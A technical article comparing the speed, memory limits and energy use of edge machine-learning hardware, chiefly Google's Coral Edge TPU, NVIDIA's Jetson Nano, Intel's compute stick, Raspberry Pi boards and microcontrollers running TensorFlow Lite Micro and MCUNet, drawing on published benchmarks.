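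On the Intel stick, by contrast, an unsupported layer produces an error message, according to OpenVINO's *VPU Devices*. The developer can write a custom version of the layer or turn on a mode that sends unsupported layers to another device, such as the main processor. On the Nano, a layer that TensorRT cannot optimise can still run in ordinary TensorFlow, generally on the same graphics processor.

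In 2019 these restrictions affected ordinary models. Antonini and colleagues wanted to test a network that recognises activities such as commuting from motion sensor data. The accelerators did not support its final stage, an LSTM (a common type of layer for sequential data), so they had to leave it out. Google later added support for a basic LSTM to the Edge TPU.

Coral users could still adapt some models on the device, but only their last layer. Google's software computes the image features on the Edge TPU and the last layer's weights on the ordinary processor. One method can learn a new category from as few as five pictures. It requires a specially prepared model, so users have far fewer models to choose from than on the Nano. Retraining only the last layer can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the aircraft classifier described earlier.

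### Inception V4 on an 8-megabyte chip

Inception V4 is a large image classifier with 43.0 million weights. It performs 12.3 billion multiply-adds per image, or about 24.6 billion operations. At 4 TOPS, the Edge TPU would need 6 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

At 8 bits each, the weights take up 43 megabytes, so at least 35 megabytes cannot fit on the chip. The actual amount is a little higher because of the space the program needs and the rule about whole layers. Villarrubia and colleagues found that the compiler put 6.13 mebibytes on the chip and left 36.30 mebibytes (about 38 megabytes) outside. The weights left outside have to cross the connection for every image.

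The connection inside the Dev Board is a single second-generation PCI Express lane, according to Google Coral's *System-on-Module datasheet* (2019). The USB Accelerator uses USB 3.0, which Google Coral's *USB Accelerator datasheet* (2019) rates at 5 gigabits per second. The PCI Express lane runs at the same rate, and both links use ten bits to send each byte, so neither can deliver more than 500 megabytes per second. At that rate, transferring 38 megabytes takes 76 milliseconds.

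Actual transfers are slower than this ceiling. *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for two nearly identical fully connected networks on an Edge TPU with a PCI Express connection. One just fitted on the chip and took 0.17 milliseconds. The other was about 4% larger, which pushed one layer of 2.63 mebibytes into the host's memory, and it took 7.42 milliseconds. The difference implies a transfer rate of about 380 megabytes per second. At that rate, Inception V4's weights would take 100 milliseconds to transfer.

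The transfer alone therefore takes an estimated 76 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 6 for the arithmetic. Measured times for the whole model are close to this. Villarrubia and colleagues recorded 83 milliseconds, and Google lists 85 for the USB Accelerator and 102 for the Dev Board. NVIDIA measured 9 frames per second on the Dev Board, or 111 milliseconds per frame.

Computation takes a larger share of the time than the estimate suggests. Ng, Hanafy and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Processing for Multi-Tenant Inference on Memory-Constrained Edge TPUs*, cut Inception V4 into pieces that each fit on the chip, timed them separately, and compared the sum with the time for the whole model. They attributed 62.4% of the total to swapping weights. If the same share applied to the 83 milliseconds above, computation would take about 31 milliseconds, five times the theoretical figure, and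 swapping would add 52. Sending 38 megabytes over this link takes longer than 52 milliseconds, so the chip presumably computes some layers while it loads others.

An older USB port slows the accelerator much more. The Raspberry Pi 3B+ has only USB 2.0, which Antonini and colleagues list at 480 megabits (60 megabytes) per second. A Coral USB Accelerator on that computer would take more than 0.6 seconds to process each Inception V4 image.

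A slow link delays convolutional networks less because they reuse their weights. When Villarrubia and colleagues repeated their experiment with convolutional networks, the time rose by about half, from 41 to 62 milliseconds, once the network became slightly too large to fit. For the fully connected networks, the time had risen 44-fold.

Switching between models can cause the same delay even when each is small, because the Edge TPU by default holds the weights of only one model at a time. Reloading MobileNetV2 takes at least 8 milliseconds at the link's top speed, three times as long as the model takes to classify an image. A developer can avoid this by compiling several models together, as long as they all fit.

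There are two ways to ease the memory shortage without designing a new chip. Villarrubia and colleagues spread Inception V4 over seven Edge TPUs, each holding part of the model and passing its results to the next. The average time fell to 14 milliseconds per image. At the January 2020 price of $34.99 per card, seven cards would have cost about $245, plus the price of a computer with enough slots for them. Ng and colleagues instead ran the last layers of large models on the ordinary processor. The final parts of Inception V4 ran about as fast there as on the Edge TPU, and moving them freed space for other weights. This method, which chose the dividing point automatically, reduced the average delay for a single model by up to 63.8%.

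The Jetson Nano, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. At 16 bits, Inception V4's weights take up 86 megabytes of its 4 gigabytes, and reading them once takes 3.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 52 milliseconds at 472 GFLOPS. NVIDIA measured 11 frames per second on the Nano, which is slightly faster than the Coral board, even though the Coral's advertised speed is over eight times the Nano's.

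The Intel stick can hold the same 86 megabytes in its own package's memory, so in principle only the image and the answer would need to cross the USB cable. But when NVIDIA tried Inception V4 on a stick attached to a Raspberry Pi 3, the model did not run.

### A narrow chip or a flexible one

At their advertised peaks, the Edge TPU uses 0.5 picojoules per operation and the Jetson Nano, in its 10-watt mode, uses 21. These figures overstate the difference, because the Nano's also covers an ordinary processor and memory. Google measured 8.5 watts for the whole Coral Dev Board in a test that also kept the graphics, wireless network and display busy. On that basis, the Coral board uses about 2 picojoules per operation, a tenth as much as the Nano. The Nano also uses 16-bit numbers, which need larger circuits.

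The difference in efficiency affects how many images a board can process more than how much power it draws. The Coral board used 4.0 watts when idle. For a wildlife camera that looks at one picture a minute, the Edge TPU's efficient arithmetic would hardly change battery life, and switching the board off between pictures would help far more. Even a 2-watt chip can get hot in a small case. Google let users run the USB Accelerator at full or half speed. It warned that the device could burn skin at full speed and recommended that setting only at ambient temperatures up to 25 °C.

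NVIDIA used its launch tests to argue that the Nano was more flexible than competing products. Of the 14 combinations of model and image size it listed, all 14 ran on the Nano, nine on the Intel stick and three on the Coral board. NVIDIA attributed the failures to small memories, unsupported layers and other hardware or software limits. The exact count doesn't mean much, because NVIDIA chose the models and was testing its own product against competitors'. Some of the failures were probably due to immature software, since Google's benchmarks include ResNet-50 and VGG19, two of the models that had not run on Coral in NVIDIA's tests. But better software could not increase the Edge TPU's on-chip memory, and VGG19 takes about a third of a second per image in Google's benchmarks.

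Buyers of the Edge TPU also relied on the next few years' models resembling those of 2019. This was a fairly safe assumption for cameras, since small convolutional networks remained useful, but it failed for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Ng and colleagues limited their 2026 study to convolutional networks because the Edge TPU does not natively support several operations that transformers need. A programmable chip like the Nano's can run those operations once someone writes the code, although the model still has to fit in 4 gigabytes of memory.

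## How fast were the boards in tests?

When NVIDIA launched the Jetson Nano in March 2019, it published speed tests of the board and three competing set-ups. The results are in frames per second. NVIDIA ran its own board with its TensorRT software and gave it one image at a time, as a live camera would. These are five of the fourteen tests:

| Model | Jetson Nano | Coral Dev Board | Raspberry Pi 3 with Intel stick | Raspberry Pi 3 alone |
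|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 64 | 130 | 30 | 2.5 |
| SSD MobileNetV2 (small images) | 39 | 48 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 36 | did not run | 16 | 1.4 |
| VGG19 | 10 | did not run | 5 | 0.5 |
| OpenPose | 14 | did not run | 5 | did not run |

SSD MobileNetV2 is an object detector built on MobileNetV2, and OpenPose finds the positions of people's limbs. The other three models are image classifiers.

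The Raspberry Pi with no added accelerator did not run nine of the fourteen tests. Coral did not run eleven, in some cases probably because of the immature software mentioned earlier. NVIDIA did not say which of its general explanations applied to which test. It was selling a competing product, so it had little reason to find out.

Later in 2019, Hadidi, Cao and colleagues got ResNet-50 running on the Coral board for their paper *Characterizing the Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Commercial Edge Devices*. It took 65 milliseconds per image, compared with 32 on the Nano, so the Coral board would have been slower in this test anyway.

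NVIDIA's figures for its own board hold up well. Its 36 frames per second on ResNet-50, or 28 milliseconds per image, is close to the independent result. Its figure for Coral on MobileNetV2 looks too low. NVIDIA reported 130 frames per second, or 7.7 milliseconds per image, while Hadidi and colleagues measured 2.9 milliseconds. NVIDIA listed a larger image size, with 1.8 times as many pixels, but that would only raise 2.9 milliseconds to about 5.2. Coral's new software or a hurried set-up may explain the remaining difference. Coral was six times as fast as the Nano on this model in the independent test, compared with twice as fast in NVIDIA's figures.

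The host computer may also have slowed the Intel stick, since the Raspberry Pi 3 has only the older, slower type of USB port. *Benchmarking Edge Computing Devices for Grape Bunches and Trunks Detection* (2022) cites a test of SSD MobileNetV2 by Puchtler and Peinl in which the stick ran at 23 frames per second and the Nano at only 15.9. The Coral USB Accelerator was the fastest at 55, and a Raspberry Pi 4 ran at 4.

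### The Munich tests

In 2021, Baller and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published *DeepEdgeBench*, which compared four boards and a microcontroller. Each device classified 5,000 images from ImageNet. The researchers timed only the neural network, not the loading and resizing of images. A separate computer recorded the power use from a laboratory power supply, so the measurement did not take up any of the device's computing time. The computer and the device synchronised their clocks to within a millisecond, so the researchers could match each power reading to what the device was doing.

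The main test used a wider MobileNetV2 with 6.06 million weights. The Coral board ran it in 8-bit integers and the Nano in floating point. Rounding to 8 bits reduced the share of correct answers only slightly, from about 73.3% to 72.7%.

| Device | Time per image, main processor only (8-bit) | Time per image with accelerator | Energy for 5,000 images, in watt-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Dev Board | 216 ms | 4.2 ms | 1.5 |
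| Jetson Nano, TensorRT within TensorFlow | 132 ms | 21 ms | 30.6 |
| Jetson Nano, TensorRT alone | 132 ms | 24 ms | 13.6 |
| ASUS Tinker Edge R | 117 ms | about 23 ms at most (8-bit) | 9.6 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 128 ms | no accelerator | 37.6 |

A watt-minute is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a minute, or 60 joules. The Coral board used about 0.019 joules per image, and the Nano used 0.16 in its more energy-efficient set-up. The Nano's figure of 30.6 watt-minutes is hard to believe because it implies an average of almost 18 watts over the 103-second run, although the researchers had set the board to its 10-watt mode.

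The limit of 23 milliseconds for the Tinker Edge R is an estimate from its energy use. The board draws 4.9 watts when idle, so 9.6 watt-minutes could have powered it for at most about two minutes. Its neural processor took 152 milliseconds per image with the floating-point version of the model, so the chip's speed depended heavily on quantisation.

The Coral board had the slowest main processor of the four, but ran 52 times as fast with its accelerator. A model that did not compile for the Edge TPU therefore ran slower on the Coral than on a plain Raspberry Pi 4. The Nano's graphics processor was less than seven times as fast as its main processor in floating point.

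#### Energy at low frame rates

The Coral board used much less energy per image, but the Nano drew less power when idle. With a network cable attached, the idle Nano drew 1.39 watts and the Coral board 3.08. Hadidi and colleagues measured similar figures, 1.25 watts for the Nano and 3.24 for the Coral board.

The number of images per minute determines which board uses less energy overall. If a board draws $P$ watts when idle and needs $e$ extra joules for each image, it uses $60P + ne$ joules in a minute with $n$ images. From the published measurements, $e$ is about 0.006 for Coral and 0.13 for the Nano with TensorRT alone. The two boards use the same energy when

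$$n = \frac{60 \times (3.08 - 1.39)}{0.1305 - 0.0057} \approx 810$$

According to Baller and colleagues, the Nano uses less energy than the Coral board below a break-even point of 853 images a minute, or about 14 a second. At one image a second, for example, the Nano would average about 1.5 watts and the Coral board 3.1. These figures assume the more energy-efficient software. With the 30.6 watt-minute figure, the break-even point would fall to about 300 images a minute.

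The abstract of *DeepEdgeBench* misstates this result. It says the Nano "performs faster" than the other devices when it spends less than 29.3% of its time on inference, but the underlying results are about energy. Coral processes each image about five times as fast as the Nano, no matter how rarely images arrive.

By the same reasoning, the Raspberry Pi 4 used less energy than the Coral board when both processed fewer than 238 images a minute, even without an accelerator. All these comparisons assume that the board stays on between images.

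#### The microcontroller

The Arduino Nano 33 BLE, a microcontroller board with 256 kilobytes of working memory, could not hold the main test model. Baller and colleagues instead gave it a small version of the older MobileNetV1 that had about a twelfth as many weights and classified only 36% of images correctly. The Arduino took 11.5 seconds per image, while a Raspberry Pi 4 took 4.4 milliseconds and the Coral board took less than 2 milliseconds.

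The Arduino used about 62 watt-minutes for the 5,000 images, compared with 0.25 for the Coral board. (The paper gives the Arduino's figure in watt-hours, but that would mean an average of almost 4 watts for a board that idles at 0.036.) The Arduino was very inefficient per image, but it could still be the best choice for occasional use, such as in a battery-powered sensor that needs only a rough answer every few minutes. Running constantly at its maximum of five images a minute, it averaged 0.063 watts, less than a twentieth of what the Nano drew while idle.

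### Measured speed and advertised speed

The boards in the Munich tests reached only a small part of their advertised speed. The wider MobileNetV2 has 1.4 times as many channels in each layer as the standard version, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, to about 1.2 billion operations per image. At its advertised 4 TOPS, the Edge TPU would process an image in 0.3 milliseconds, but it took 4.2, so it ran at 7% of its peak speed. The Nano would need 2.5 milliseconds at its advertised 472 GFLOPS but took 21, so it ran at 12% of its peak. If that run used 32-bit numbers, for which the Nano's peak is half as high, the figure would be about a quarter.

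Hadidi and colleagues timed enough models to show when this happens. The table compares their measured times with times calculated from the advertised peak speeds, counting each multiply-add as two operations.

| Model | Operations per image | Nano, measured | Share of Nano's peak | Edge TPU, measured | Share of Edge TPU's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.64 billion | 18 ms | 8% | 2.9 ms | 6% |
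| ResNet-50 | 8.3 billion | 32 ms | 55% | 65 ms | 3% |
| Inception V4 | 24.5 billion | 95 ms | 55% | 102.5 ms | 6% |
| VGG16 | 30.9 billion | 92 ms | 71% | 365 ms | 2% |

The Nano beat the Edge TPU on ResNet-50 with an eighth of its advertised speed. On large models, the Nano came reasonably close to its peak because their big layers keep all 128 cores busy. The Edge TPU spent most of its time on these models waiting for weights that did not fit on the chip.

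On small models, both chips lost time to work other than arithmetic. A 224-by-224 colour image is about 150 kilobytes. At the 380 megabytes per second estimated earlier, sending it to the Edge TPU takes 0.4 milliseconds, longer than the theoretical time for the whole calculation. MobileNetV2 also has layers that filter each channel separately. In these layers, the grid cannot use an input value for 64 different outputs at once, so many of its cells probably sit idle.

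*Facial Expression Recognition at the Edge* (Mohammadi, Khan and co-authors, 2023) provides more evidence of fixed overhead on the Nano. It reports tests of more than a thousand tiny networks on 48-by-48 grey images of faces. The Nano averaged 1.93 milliseconds per image in its high-power mode and 1.92 in its low-power mode, although the low-power mode reduces the graphics processor's clock speed by about 30%. The faster clock made no difference because fixed overhead, rather than arithmetic, took up most of the time. In the Munich tests, the Tinker Edge R ran the smallest model slightly slower with its neural processor than without it.

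*Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices*, a paper by Google researchers and academic partners, reported somewhat better figures for the Edge TPU, which averaged 24% of its peak speed across 24 Google models. Convolutional and similar networks averaged 40.7%, with a minimum of 10.2%, while speech models and other networks for sequential data stayed below 1%. Sequential models use each weight only once per step, and 11.9% of their weights fitted in the chip's memory. According to the paper, making that memory eight times as large would cut the delay by only 37.6%.

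The 40.7% figure is difficult to check because Google did not disclose the models. The study also puts the chip's peak at 2 trillion operations per second (TOPS), half the advertised number, possibly only because it counts a multiply-add as one operation. In tests by Villarrubia and colleagues, the best result on a real model was about 0.6 TOPS, or 15% of the advertised peak. The lower figures are probably the better guide for someone who bought a board and downloaded a public model.

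Even the number of operations in a model is a poor guide to its speed. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) compares two small vision models on the Jetson Orin Nano, a later NVIDIA board. The model with fewer operations was slower, taking 3.6 milliseconds per image compared with 2.6 for the other.

### Why the rankings changed from test to test

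The choice of model had the largest effect on which board won. Tobiasz, Graszka and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Devices Inference Performance Comparison*, ran 3,095 combinations of models and settings on four devices, one image at a time. Their main results leave out the last part of each network, which turns image features into a category, because developers often replace it. These are the average times for 224-by-224 images:

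| Model | Coral USB Accelerator | Coral card | Jetson Nano | Intel stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.7 ms | 3.5 ms | 12.1 ms | 24.8 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 37.1 ms | 44.0 ms | 28.5 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Inception V3 | 36.0 ms | 43.1 ms | 27.5 ms | 28.8 ms |
| VGG16 | 28.0 ms | 31.9 ms | 203.5 ms | 100.1 ms |

Coral was faster on MobileNetV2, and the Nano was faster on ResNet-50 and Inception V3, whose weights do not fit on the Edge TPU. The VGG16 result seems to contradict Hadidi and colleagues, who found the Nano four times as fast as Coral. The main reason is that this test left out VGG16's last three layers, which are fully connected and hold about 124 million of its 138 million weights. At 380 megabytes per second, those weights would take about 325 milliseconds to reach the Edge TPU. Adding that to the 28 milliseconds measured without them gives 353, close to the 365 that Hadidi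 and colleagues recorded for the full network. The Nano's time is harder to explain, since it took more than twice as long as in 2019 to do slightly less work. Its time also varied a great deal from one image to the next.

Software could affect speed as much as the chip did. Hadidi and colleagues ran MobileNetV2 on the Nano in 118 milliseconds with PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, and in 18 milliseconds with TensorRT. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the same model took 8.3 seconds with PyTorch and 0.48 seconds with TensorFlow Lite, a seventeenfold difference that is larger than the gap between many of the boards.

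The Nano could lose almost all of its speed advantage when its memory filled up. Baller and colleagues ran SSD MobileNetV2 in ordinary TensorFlow, and the Nano took 417 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 433 for the Raspberry Pi 4. The model and software had filled the Nano's 4 gigabytes of memory, so the system moved some of the data to the much slower memory card. NVIDIA reported 39 frames per second for a model of the same name, which is about 16 times as fast.

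Memory and software also affected which models each device could run. The Nano was the only device to complete all of NVIDIA's tests. In the comparison by Tobiasz and colleagues, however, the Intel stick was the most versatile. With larger images of 512 by 512 pixels, the Nano ran out of memory on ResNet-50, Inception V3 and VGG16. The stick completed all three, though VGG16 took half a second.

The accelerators' speed also depended on the computer they were plugged into. Tobiasz and colleagues tested the Coral USB Accelerator with a modern Intel processor and the Coral card in a small board computer, which may explain why the USB version was faster. Mohammadi and Khan plugged the USB Accelerator into a Raspberry Pi and found it slower than the Coral Dev Board, which has the same chip. Their tiny networks took 1.87 milliseconds on the USB Accelerator and 0.47 milliseconds on the Dev Board.

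Coral had an advantage in nearly every test because it used 8-bit numbers, while the Nano used 16 bits or more. Tobiasz and colleagues note that the Nano does not support 8-bit arithmetic. The comparison was fair for a buyer whose model tolerated the rounding, but it does not show that Coral's chip would be faster than the Nano's at the same arithmetic.

Most of these tests used a batch size of one, so the device finished each image before starting the next. Larger batches help a graphics processor because it can reuse the weights it has just read. *On the Sustainability of AI Inferences in the Edge* (Sobhani, Ifath and colleagues, 2025) reports that batches of 16 to 32 reduced the Nano's time per image by up to 20%. That is useful for sorting stored photographs, but a robot would have to wait for the batch to fill.

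Sobhani and colleagues tested twelve models, from simple statistical classifiers to small language models, on a Raspberry Pi 4 alone, the Pi with each of the two USB accelerators, and the Nano. The Nano was fastest on the language models and most of the simpler neural networks. The study gives conflicting results for ResNet-50, with the Nano fastest in the text but Coral fastest in the summary table.

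The study ranks the plain Raspberry Pi as the lowest energy user on ten of the twelve models. This seems to contradict the Munich results because the researchers subtracted each device's idle power, which decided the Munich comparison at low frame rates. They also added up the power readings over each run and labelled the total in watts, which is how the Nano, a 10-watt board, came to have a figure of 93 watts for one language model. These totals reflect accumulated energy and are not comparable with the power figures from other studies. *DeepEdgeBench* is more useful for choosing a battery because it reports idle and working energy separately. *A Case Study on Energy-Efficient Edge AI Crack Segmentation* (2026), one of several recent studies that still include Coral, measured the Coral card and its Raspberry Pi 5 host together for the same practical reason.

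Steady timing can matter more than average speed for a machine that has to react. In the 2023 tests, the Nano averaged 12.1 milliseconds per image on MobileNetV2, but individual images took between 5.2 and 17.6 milliseconds. The Coral USB Accelerator took between 2.4 and 3.0 milliseconds. Tobiasz and colleagues warned designers of time-critical systems about the Nano's delays.

Later object detectors reduced Coral's lead. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) collects published results and finds that the Edge TPU exceeds 100 frames per second on some older detectors but is considerably slower on the more complex EfficientDet family. On one EfficientDet model, a Coral USB Accelerator with a Raspberry Pi 5 took 84 milliseconds, the original Jetson Nano took 87, and the Jetson Orin Nano took 23.

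A complete product also has to capture images, resize them and act on the results. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), which measures cucumbers with a depth camera, points out that the detector is not always the slowest stage, so its speed alone does not predict the speed of the system. If the other stages took 20 milliseconds per image, the Munich timings would give a total of 24 milliseconds for the Coral board and 41 for the Nano. The Coral product would then be less than twice as fast as the Nano product, even though its chip runs the detector about five times as fast.

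## Was a special chip needed at all?

In many of these tests, a Raspberry Pi without an accelerator was far slower than the other devices, partly because of its software. In 2019 the scientist and journalist Alasdair Allan spent about six months testing the new accelerators for the electronics site Hackster. He found that changing the software brought a plain Raspberry Pi 4 level with two of them.

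### Allan's tests of 2019

On every device, Allan ran an object detector 10,000 times on the same photograph of a banana and an apple, shrunk to 300 by 300 pixels, and averaged how long the runs took. He left out the first run, which takes longer because the model has to load. The detectors were SSD MobileNetV2 and a slimmed-down version of its predecessor, SSD MobileNetV1.

Allan first ran the Raspberry Pi with ordinary TensorFlow, and readers complained that he should have used TensorFlow Lite. *Benchmarking TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite on the Raspberry Pi* reported that the switch roughly doubled the speed of a Raspberry Pi 3. On the Pi 4, it made the detectors three to four times as fast, according to *Benchmarking TensorFlow Lite on the New Raspberry Pi 4, Model B*. The Pi 4 was then about as fast as the Jetson Nano and Intel's stick. A Pi 4 with 4 gigabytes of memory cost $55 and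 the Nano $99, so Allan saw no reason to buy a Nano for machine learning.

Quantisation probably accounts for much of the gain. Allan's TensorFlow Lite models used 8-bit numbers. The Pi's processor has instructions that work on 128 bits at a time, which is enough for sixteen 8-bit numbers but only four 32-bit ones.

Google's Coral products stayed well ahead. Allan gives these times in *Benchmarking Machine Learning on the New Raspberry Pi 4, Model B*:

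| Set-up | SSD MobileNetV1 | SSD MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 with Coral USB Accelerator | 14.9 ms | 18.2 ms |
| Coral Dev Board | 15.7 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 3 with Coral USB Accelerator | 49.3 ms | 58.1 ms |

The Pi 4's faster USB ports cut the Coral accelerator's inference times by more than two thirds. Allan reported in *Benchmarking the Intel Neural Compute Stick on the New Raspberry Pi 4* that the same ports made Intel's stick only 20 to 30% faster. The Pi 3's slow ports were therefore not the main limit on the stick's speed.

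The claim that a Pi 4 matched a Nano depends on how well the Nano's owner had tuned its software. Allan later wrote that the Coral board was about four times as fast as the Nano, which implies 60 to 85 milliseconds per image on the Nano. NVIDIA's own result for SSD MobileNetV2 works out to 26 milliseconds. Allan ran TensorRT from within TensorFlow and timed some set-up work along with the network, because he wanted to know what speed an average developer would get. In the Munich tests, which timed only the network, the Nano classified images more than five times as fast as the Pi 4.

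### One bit per weight

The start-up Xnor.ai used even fewer than 8 bits per weight. Its AI2GO software ran binary-weight networks, which store only the sign of each weight, in a single bit, and share a scale among many weights. The weights take about a thirty-second of the memory they need at 32 bits, and the processor can add and subtract inputs instead of multiplying them.

The rounding is severe. The three weights from the earlier worked example are 0.537, −0.251 and 0.318, with inputs of 1.00, 0.50 and 2.00. If the shared scale is the weights' average size, 0.369, the output is (1.00 − 0.50 + 2.00) × 0.369, or 0.92, whereas the exact answer is 1.05. A developer therefore has to train the network with binary weights from the start, or at least retrain it, so that it learns to compensate for errors of this size.

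On a Raspberry Pi 3 with no accelerator, Xnor's detector ran about four times as fast as Allan's detector in ordinary TensorFlow and twice as fast as the TensorFlow Lite version. It took 79.5 milliseconds on a Pi 4, close to the 71 milliseconds that a 2016 MacBook Pro needed for SSD MobileNetV2. (Allan's first attempt on the Pi 4 took 90.9 milliseconds, because the processor reached 84 °C and slowed itself down. A small fan solved this.)

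These times come from different models, as Allan stressed in *Benchmarking the Xnor AI2GO Platform on the Raspberry Pi*. Xnor's detector was limited to a couple of dozen kinds of kitchen object. The company did not disclose the training data, and the software gave no confidence score for each detection. The detector found the banana and the apple, but that is very little evidence of its accuracy. The free version stopped after 13,500 images per run, and Allan could not find out what a commercial licence cost.

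Even so, the result led him to wonder in *The Big Benchmarking Roundup* whether the industry had started "optimising in hardware just a little too soon". Of the systems he had tried, Coral and Xnor were the two fastest for their price. Both used low-precision numbers, but Xnor needed no special chip. He suggested exploring software further before building more hardware.

However, low precision explains only part of Coral's speed, because in the Munich tests the Edge TPU was 52 times as fast as a processor that also used 8-bit numbers.

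Allan returned to the question in 2024 with *Benchmarking TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite on Raspberry Pi 5*. The Pi 5 ran his detectors almost five times as fast as the Pi 4 and about as fast as a Coral accelerator. He wrote that this seemed to support his doubts. The result is better evidence that general-purpose processors catch up than that special chips were unnecessary in 2019, because the improvement took four years by his account and came mostly from a new processor.

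Allan described another drawback of special chips. Google seemed to have stopped updating Coral's Python library in 2021, and by 2024 the library no longer worked with current versions of Python. A Raspberry Pi owner who used only the main processor did not depend on one company's support for a special chip.

### Neural networks on microcontrollers

Software made an even larger difference on microcontrollers. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there are over 250 billion of them in the world and that they typically cost less than a few dollars each. Most have no operating system or file system and cannot allocate memory while a program runs. Before TensorFlow Lite Micro, engineers usually wrote separate software for each chip and adapted each model by hand.

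TensorFlow Lite Micro, which Google started in 2018, works without any of the three missing features. A developer trains and quantises a model on a larger computer, then converts its file into a list of numbers in the program's source code. The list goes into the microcontroller's flash, its permanent storage, and the program reads the weights from there without unpacking them.

The developer also names the operations the model uses, and the finished program leaves out the rest. Then the developer reserves one fixed block of working memory, called the arena. When the device starts, the software works out how long it must keep each layer's output. It sorts these outputs by size and puts each into the first gap that is large enough, so two outputs that are never needed at the same time can share space. After this, it requests no more memory. To process a sound or an image, it runs the operations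 in order and returns the result.

The part that reads the model and calls the operations takes up less than 2 kilobytes. David and colleagues measured total memory use of 12.8 kilobytes for a network that detects the phrase "OK Google" and 81.8 kilobytes for one that detects whether a person is in a picture.

The Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, a small hobby board from 2019, had room for both. It had a 64-megahertz processor, 256 kilobytes of working memory, 1 megabyte of flash and several sensors, including a microphone. TensorFlow Lite Micro was available as an Arduino library. A close relative of this board needed 11.5 seconds per image in the Munich tests, but the model it ran had to choose between 1,000 categories. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), first written for a 2022 conference, used five tasks better suited to such chips: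 recognising two wake words, recognising ten spoken commands, detecting a person, classifying very small images and detecting unusual machine noises. The models took up 19 to 301 kilobytes.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each layer of software contributed. They ran the wake-word model on an 80-megahertz microcontroller and added one layer at a time:

| Software | Time | Working memory | Energy |
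|---|---|---|---|
| Plain C code | 488 ms | 6.6 KB | 54.2 mJ |
| With Arm's neural-network library | 46 ms | 4.1 KB | 5.1 mJ |
| With the library and an operating system | 48 ms | 8.1 KB | 8.4 mJ |
| With TensorFlow Lite Micro as well | 49 ms | 11.8 KB | 9.5 mJ |

The library from Arm, which designs the processor cores, made the same chip more than ten times as fast. The gain varies with the model. David and colleagues found that Arm's library made the person detector about four times as fast but the "OK Google" model only 25% faster.

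The shape of a model's layers also affects its speed. On the Arduino, one layer of the person detector took 66 milliseconds, while another with twice as many multiply-adds took 40. The slower layer had too few input channels for the library's fast instructions, so the processor did most of the multiplications one at a time.

Benchmarks for these devices have become more standardised. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) describes the MLPerf Tiny suite, which measures accuracy, delay and energy on tasks such as detecting people and analysing machine noise. Shared tests matter because the software can change a result tenfold.

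### MCUNet

In *MCUNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed the model and the software together. Their main test chip had 320 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of flash. The 8-bit MobileNetV2 needs 3.4 megabytes of storage and, in ordinary software, 1.7 megabytes of working memory, over five times what the chip had.

The TinyEngine software turns a model into a program that contains only the code for that model. The program needs no general interpreter, which saves working memory. TinyEngine also reuses memory within a layer. When a layer filters each channel separately, ordinary software stores all the input and output channels, or 192 for a layer with 96 channels. TinyEngine keeps the first output in a spare buffer and writes each later output over an input it no longer needs, so it needs space for only 97 channels.

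The search program, TinyNAS, finds a model that fits in the chip's memory. It combines 12 image sizes with 9 network widths to make 108 families of networks. It draws sample networks from each family, discards those that do not fit, and picks the family whose remaining networks do the most arithmetic on average. Within a family, networks that do more arithmetic tend to be more accurate, and counting operations takes much less computation than training each network. TinyNAS then trains one large network that contains all the candidates in the chosen family and searches it for the best one.

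Lin and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together. These are the shares of ImageNet pictures that each combination classified correctly on the 320-kilobyte chip:

| Model | With Arm's library | With TinyEngine |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, shrunk to fit | 35.2% | 47.4% |
| Model found by TinyNAS | 55.5% | 61.8% |

Better software raised the accuracy of the MobileNetV2 design by 12 points, because the memory it saved left room for a larger model. MCUNet, using 4-bit numbers, reached 70.7% accuracy on a chip with 512 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash, compared with 72.0% for the full MobileNetV2. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports 71.8% for a later version of MCUNet within the same memory.

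These microcontrollers cost $5 or less, according to Lin and colleagues, but they were slow. When the 320-kilobyte chip had to process five images a second, MCUNet's accuracy fell to 49.9%, and at ten a second it fell to 40.5%. The chips were better suited to spoken commands, where a model that distinguished 35 words was right 91% of the time at ten inferences a second.

TinyEngine's results seem to conflict with those of David and colleagues, who found that TensorFlow Lite Micro's interpreter added less than 0.1% to the running time of the person detector and about 4% to that of the "OK Google" model. Lin and colleagues reported that interpreter overhead was up to 22% in time and 65% of peak memory. The measurements of Zhang and colleagues fall in between, with TensorFlow Lite Micro adding 3% to running time but 46% to working memory. Google accepted this overhead so that a developer could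 update a model without rebuilding the whole program.

### What accelerators still did better

One reason to buy an accelerator was to handle several cameras. Allan's comparison with the Nano suggests that a Pi 4 alone took about 80 milliseconds per image. At that speed it could process 12 frames a second, enough for one camera at ten frames a second. With a Coral USB Accelerator, which took 18.2 milliseconds per image, it could process 55 frames a second, enough for five such cameras if the Pi could decode the video in time. Speed also helps with a single camera. Bee Wilkerson, whose tests Hackster covered in *Bee Wilkerson's Machine Learning Shootout Shows You the Model You Need*, pointed out that a robot is more likely to keep up with a pet if it detects the animal more often.

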